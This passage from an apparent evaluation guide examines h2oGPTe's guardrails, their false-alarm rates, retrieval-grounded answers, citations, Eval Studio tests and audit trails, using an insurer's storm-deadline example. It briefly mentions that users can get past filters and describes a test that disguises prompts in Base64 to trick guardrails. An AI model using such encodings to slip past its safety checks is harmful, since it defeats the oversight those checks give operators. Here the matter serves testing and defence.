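By then the user may have read or copied the earlier batches, which had passed the check on their own. A set of instructions can look harmless until the last paragraph makes its purpose clear. A customer who can't let users see such content even briefly would need to hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, and H2O.ai documents no simple setting for that. Administrators can change how often the checks run, or turn them off for answers and agent steps, but either change requires redeploying the software.

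For agents, h2oGPTe replaces the text of a violating step with a notice. If the step contains code or a tool's output, h2oGPTe removes it from the timeline and leaves the rest of the reply. The documentation describes this as control over what the user sees, and doesn't state that the check runs before the agent acts. If an agent has already changed a record, hiding the step doesn't undo the change. Limiting which tools an agent may use is better protection against unwanted changes.

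h2oGPTe also withholds any agent-generated file that it can't verify as clean, including files it can't scan, and doesn't notify the user separately. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet and received only a paragraph of text might reasonably conclude that the agent had failed. The help desk should know about this behaviour before staff start using agents.

### How often the guardrails are wrong

H2O.ai does not appear to have published detection or false-alarm rates for either check. Results for Prompt Guard or Llama Guard 3 would be of limited use to most customers, because the documented defaults use neither model and H2O.ai has rewritten the category definitions. Determined users can get past such filters, so a low number of violations doesn't prove that nobody is misusing the system.

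H2O.ai acknowledges that false alarms from system-wide guardrails can cause harmless requests to agents, such as arithmetic or a web search, to fail. The same request may pass one time and fail the next. As a workaround, the company suggests turning off the default guardrails for new chats, and for the Collection too if it has them. A customer who does this would lose the protection for agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot that only writes text.

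Even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when unsafe prompts are rare. In a hypothetical example, staff send 10,000 prompts, of which 50 are unsafe. A filter that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 4% of the rest would raise 45 correct alarms and 398 false ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe prompts | 45 | 5 |
| 9,950 harmless prompts | 398 | 9,552 |

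Only 45 of the 443 blocks are correct, a precision of about 10%. If the answers are also checked, with the same 4% false-alarm rate and errors independent of the first check's, about 780 of the harmless exchanges would be blocked in total. Staff who are often blocked by mistake may well switch to a chatbot their employer doesn't control.

Some products let the customer adjust this balance directly. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a threshold between 0 and 1, where a lower value catches more harmful content but also flags more safe text. H2O.ai documents no such threshold for its Guardrail LLM. An administrator can reword a definition or choose another model, but the effect of either change is hard to predict without testing. Since August 2025, Eval Studio has been able to generate a guardrail configuration from its test results, according to its *Release notes*.

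Guardrail Insights, a statistics page that H2O.ai added in July, seems to have become the Guardrails tab that *Usage Insights* describes. The tab shows administrators the number of violations, the percentage of requests flagged and the five Collections with the most violations. It also lists each violation with the user's name and the method that detected it, such as a PII detector.

These figures include false alarms. In the example above, the prompt check alone would flag 4.4% of requests, although only 0.5% were unsafe. A manager who assumed every flag on the dashboard was correct would overestimate misuse almost ninefold, and might question an employee over a false alarm.

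Reviewing a sample of blocked messages would give a better estimate of precision, but administrators can see the exact text that caused a violation only if they turn on a separate setting, which is off by default for privacy. To estimate recall, they also need messages that the filter let through, or test prompts whose correct categories they know. Rerunning these prompts after each upgrade would show whether new definitions or a new model had changed the verdicts.

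## Grounding answers in documents and testing the system

An answer can pass every PII check and guardrail and still be wrong. For example, the model could invent a deadline when the insurer's clerk asks how long a claimant has to report storm damage. A statement that is false, or that the model's sources don't support, is called a hallucination. To reduce hallucinations, h2oGPTe gives the model passages from the insurer's own documents and shows the clerk where to check the answer.

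### How h2oGPTe finds passages

During ingestion, h2oGPTe splits each document into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, h2oGPTe runs two searches. One compares embeddings, so "storm damage" can match "harm caused by high winds". The other compares words, which helps with policy numbers and other exact terms. By default, each search takes its 25 best passages, according to *Customize a Chat session*, a manual page for version 1.6.60. A reranking model scores how well the passages fit the question, and h2oGPTe sends them to the language model.

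The prompt also includes an instruction to rely on these passages. H2O.ai's sample wording in *Prompts* contains "use only the given document context". A model can fail to follow that instruction, but users can view the exact prompt it received and at least see which passages it had.

For ambiguous questions, h2oGPTe can first have the model guess an answer, then search for passages that resemble the question or the guess. If someone asks about the implications of high interest rates, the guess might mention borrowing costs and exchange rates, which gives the search more to match. A wrong guess could lead the search to the wrong passages. Other settings add neighbouring passages or work through the whole Collection, but they require more model calls. The "LLM Only" setting doesn't use the documents.

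H2O.ai also credits "proprietary techniques to mitigate hallucinations" in *h2oGPTe Agentic AI converges generative AI and predictive with purpose-built SLMs*, but doesn't name them there. The methods in its manuals are widely used elsewhere, and the reranker comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. H2O.ai may have undisclosed ones too, but a buyer can't assess those.

### Citations and highlighted passages

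In version 1.4, users got citations by choosing a prompt template called Citation. H2O.ai gives an example in the older notes on the page *What's new in h2oGPTe v1.7.x*, where the question is how to add a document to a Collection. The answer ends with five references to four versions of H2O.ai's own manual (1.1.7, 1.3.11, 1.4.9 and 1.4.11). The steps have no reference numbers, so a reader can't tell which version each step came from, but the list does show that the model was using both old and new instructions. H2O.ai suggests asking again and naming the version.

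H2O.ai no longer lists citation among its built-in templates. Since version 1.6.54 (January 2026), answers have included clickable labels that open the source document and highlight a passage. Version 1.7.1 added a side panel for these labels.

An early edition of *Chat session* describes the highlighted sections as those from which h2oGPTe took the context for its answer. The highlights therefore mark text the model received, which doesn't necessarily support a given sentence in the answer. H2O.ai doesn't describe any step that checks each label against the sentence beside it.

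*Concepts* describes an optional check called self-reflection, in which a language model reviews the answer against the retrieved passages. H2O.ai recommends it for spot checks on cheaper models and uses the most powerful model as the reviewer. If that model also wrote the answer, it may well repeat its own mistake. The review appears alongside the answer, and H2O.ai doesn't describe it as blocking anything, so someone has to read the review.

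### Searching in several steps and across documents

A single search can fail when one document refers to another. The 1.7 series improved "agentic RAG", in which an agent can search, read what it finds and search again. The agent might find the storm policy, notice a reference to a separate amendment and search for it. Version 1.7.0 also added "RLM RAG", which repeatedly refines both the search and the answer. H2O.ai says these methods improve reliability or answer quality, but its release notes include no measurements.

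Graph RAG, added in version 1.7.3, is for questions about connections, such as whether several claimants used the same repair shop. To build the graph, h2oGPTe sends every passage in the Collection to a language model, which extracts entities, such as people and companies, and the relationships between them. When someone asks a question, the system runs its usual searches, finds related entities in the graph and looks for passages that mention them. By default it searches for at most 15 entities and takes up to five passages for each. It then gives the model these passages and an analysis of the graph.

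H2O.ai is fairly open about the weaknesses of its knowledge graph in *Use a knowledge graph for collection retrieval*. The system can merge unrelated things that share a name, which for an insurer might include two claimants called John Smith. Small extraction models can miss entities. An update adds new documents but doesn't account for deleted or edited ones, so a relationship from a deleted document can remain until someone rebuilds the graph.

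Once a graph is ready, existing chats on the default Automatic setting start using Graph RAG without anyone selecting it. If the graph has no match for a question, h2oGPTe answers using the standard search. An insurer that tested its assistant before building a graph should test it again or turn off the automatic switch to Graph RAG. It should also choose the extraction model carefully, because an externally hosted one would receive the whole Collection.

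### Four ways a grounded answer can be wrong

Suppose the insurer's general policy gives claimants thirty days to report damage, but an amendment allows sixty days after a storm.

| Failure | Example | How much a citation helps |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right passage | The model receives the general policy but not the amendment, and answers "thirty days" | Very little, because the cited passage agrees with the answer |
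| The model departs from the passage | The passage gives sixty days and the answer says ninety | A lot, if the clerk opens the passage |
| The citation doesn't support the sentence | The answer is correct but links to a page about premiums | A lot, if the clerk opens the passage |
| The source is wrong or out of date | The amendment has expired, but the Collection still contains it | Somewhat, if the clerk can see the date or version |

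The missed passage is the most troublesome of these problems, because even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the citation. Self-reflection wouldn't help, since the reviewing model works from the same passages. In *Collections usage overview*, H2O.ai warns that a search may return passages from irrelevant documents and that a comparison across a Collection may not include every document. When every document matters, it recommends putting each in its own Collection and asking the question separately, which is manageable for five policies but tedious for 200.

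No search can find a date that h2oGPTe redacted at ingestion, and a graph of claimants is useless if they all share one placeholder.

To help with outdated sources, h2oGPTe can give the model a document's age and last modification date along with its text. Release 1.7.0 also groups successive versions of a file. H2O.ai doesn't say that the search prefers the newest version, so removing superseded policies from the Collection is safer.

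### How often grounded systems make mistakes

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

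Those tests used 2024 systems, so current products may do better. They also didn't include h2oGPTe, and legal questions are probably harder than looking up a deadline. The study is still good evidence that retrieval reduces errors without eliminating them, and that a vendor's assurances can't replace testing.

H2O.ai does not appear to have published a comparable error rate for h2oGPTe. In its release notes for version 1.6.0, from January 2025, it instead highlighted a first place on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. GAIA scores the final answer on tasks that can require web browsing and other tools, so an agent can do well without citing anything. The result also doesn't show how often h2oGPTe misreads a customer's policy.

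The company also advertises that its team used RAG to win a 2023 Kaggle competition on science questions. This result is more relevant here, but the contest scored answers to multiple-choice questions and didn't test h2oGPTe or its citations.

### What Eval Studio measures

Customers can measure their own error rates with Eval Studio. They connect it to h2oGPTe and supply test questions, ideally with correct answers. Eval Studio collects the system's answers and scores them with tests that H2O.ai calls evaluators. The results include a downloadable report with error analysis and logs, as *Core features* describes. H2O.ai documents more than 40 tests in *Evaluators*, of which these five bear most directly on grounding:

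| Test | How it scores an answer | Same score if repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A language model checks each statement against the retrieved passages | Not necessarily |
| Groundedness | Software compares each sentence's meaning with the passages and keeps the lowest score | Yes |
| Hallucination | A specialised model from the company Vectara compares the answer with the passages | Yes |
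| Answer correctness | A language model and a similarity measure compare the answer with one the customer supplied | Not necessarily |
| Fact-check | An h2oGPTe agent looks for false statements, searching the web if needed | Not necessarily |

Faithfulness has the simplest definition:

`faithfulness = supported statements / all statements`

Suppose the Collection contains only the expired amendment, and the clerk gets an answer with five statements:

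1. The policy covers storm damage.
2. The claimant has sixty days to report it.
3. The claimant pays the first $500.
4. The claim must include photographs.
5. Payment usually arrives within a week.

The retrieved passages support the first four statements, so faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8, above the default threshold of 0.75. The test counts the stated deadline as supported because it matches the passage, but it is wrong because the actual deadline has gone back to thirty days. If the model had left out the fifth statement, the score would rise to 1.0 and the stated deadline would still be wrong.

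Answer correctness can catch this error because it compares the system's answer with one written by the insurer. Suppose the insurer's answer makes the four points above with the correct deadline. Three statements match, two appear only in the system's answer (the wrong deadline and the payment time) and one appears only in the insurer's (the right deadline). The factual agreement score is then 3 / (3 + 0.5 × (2 + 1)), or about 0.67. By default, factual agreement makes up three-quarters of the total score and similarity of meaning the rest. Even with perfect similarity, the answer would only just reach 0.75, and in practice it would probably fall short.

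The groundedness test has a different weakness. It scores each sentence of the answer against its closest match in the passages, then reports the lowest score. This should expose a sentence on an unrelated subject. But "report within thirty days" and "report within sixty days" are so similar in wording and subject that the wrong number might barely affect the score.

The insurer can find missed passages with another test, context recall, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. This test also requires answers written in advance. The insurer would probably learn more by having someone who knows the policies write 50 answers than by running every automatic test without them.

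### Testing the other safeguards

Eval Studio can also check answers for personal data and toxic language. Since October 2024, its PII test has also been able to check retrieved passages, which it does by default. This could help a customer see whether personal data remains in the passages, though the exact prompt is better evidence of what reached the model. Another test, added in May 2025, disguises prompts with encodings such as Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. It checks whether the disguised prompts can trick the guardrails or the model into responding.

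The results depend heavily on settings. On 17 February 2025, H2O.ai lowered the default threshold for toxicity from 0.75 to 0.25, citing "empirical observations and feedback from users" in its *Change Log* (2025). A model with an average toxicity score of 0.5 would have passed before the change and failed after it. Since June 2025, Eval Studio has also given the worst possible score whenever the system under test fails to return an answer, so a network fault can lower a model's score.

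Eval Studio flags a model when its average score on a test misses the threshold, so a passing average can also hide serious failures. If 80 answers score 1.0 for faithfulness and 20 score zero, the average is 0.8 and the model passes, although a fifth of its answers have no support. A customer should check the lowest-scoring answers as well as the average, and record the thresholds and software version with every result.

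### When the vendor supplies the test

H2O.ai makes both h2oGPTe and Eval Studio and chooses the default tests and thresholds. The fact-check test also uses an h2oGPTe agent to judge answers that may come from h2oGPTe. The agent receives the question and the answer but not the retrieved passages, so it might catch a false statement about public law but has little basis for judging an answer about a private insurance policy.

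Some of H2O.ai's marketing makes the testing sound more objective than it is. The current documentation lists many tests that use language models as judges, including the faithfulness test, but an undated product page, *Enterprise h2oGPTe provides information retrieval on internal data, privately hosts LLMs*, claims that evaluation "ensures regulatory compliance by avoiding LLMs as judges". The documentation also groups some tests under SR 11-7, the bank guidance that regulators replaced in April.

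Eval Studio is still useful. Its faithfulness test is based on Ragas, an open-source library, and Vectara's model is publicly available, so a customer can repeat those measurements without H2O.ai. The tool can also run the same questions on some competing systems, including Amazon Bedrock. An insurer could have its staff grade a sample of answers without seeing the automatic scores, then compare the two. If they often disagree, the insurer should give more weight to the staff's grades.

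### Audit records and customers' experience

Tests before launch can't cover every question, so a customer also needs records to investigate bad answers later. Version 1.7.3 can send an audit trail to a separate service in H2O AI Cloud, the company's wider platform. H2O.ai says on its product page, *Enterprise h2oGPTe*, that the system logs "every prompt, retrieval, tool call, and answer". The release notes describe the trail as "comprehensive" but don't list its fields or specify how long the service keeps the records.

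An auditor reconstructing the clerk's wrong deadline would need the passages, document version, model and settings that h2oGPTe used. The insurer should try reconstructing one answer before relying on the audit trail. It should also check what happens when log redaction is on, since that setting removes document names from the runtime logs. Version 1.7.3 fixed a fault that left user information out of some API request logs, so older records may not show who made a request.

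Customer stories provide little evidence about grounding. H2O.ai reports that its fine-tuned small models reached 91% accuracy at AT&T for 35% of the previous cost, but the product page doesn't identify the task or the method used to measure accuracy. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of h2oGPTe's citations.

The US National Institutes of Health has used h2oGPTe for an assistant on an isolated network. This is a reasonable precedent for organisations that can't send documents to an outside host, but isolation doesn't make the answers more accurate, and it rules out web searches, which the fact-check test may need. A buyer that can speak to either organisation should ask how many answers its staff have checked against the cited passages and how many were wrong.
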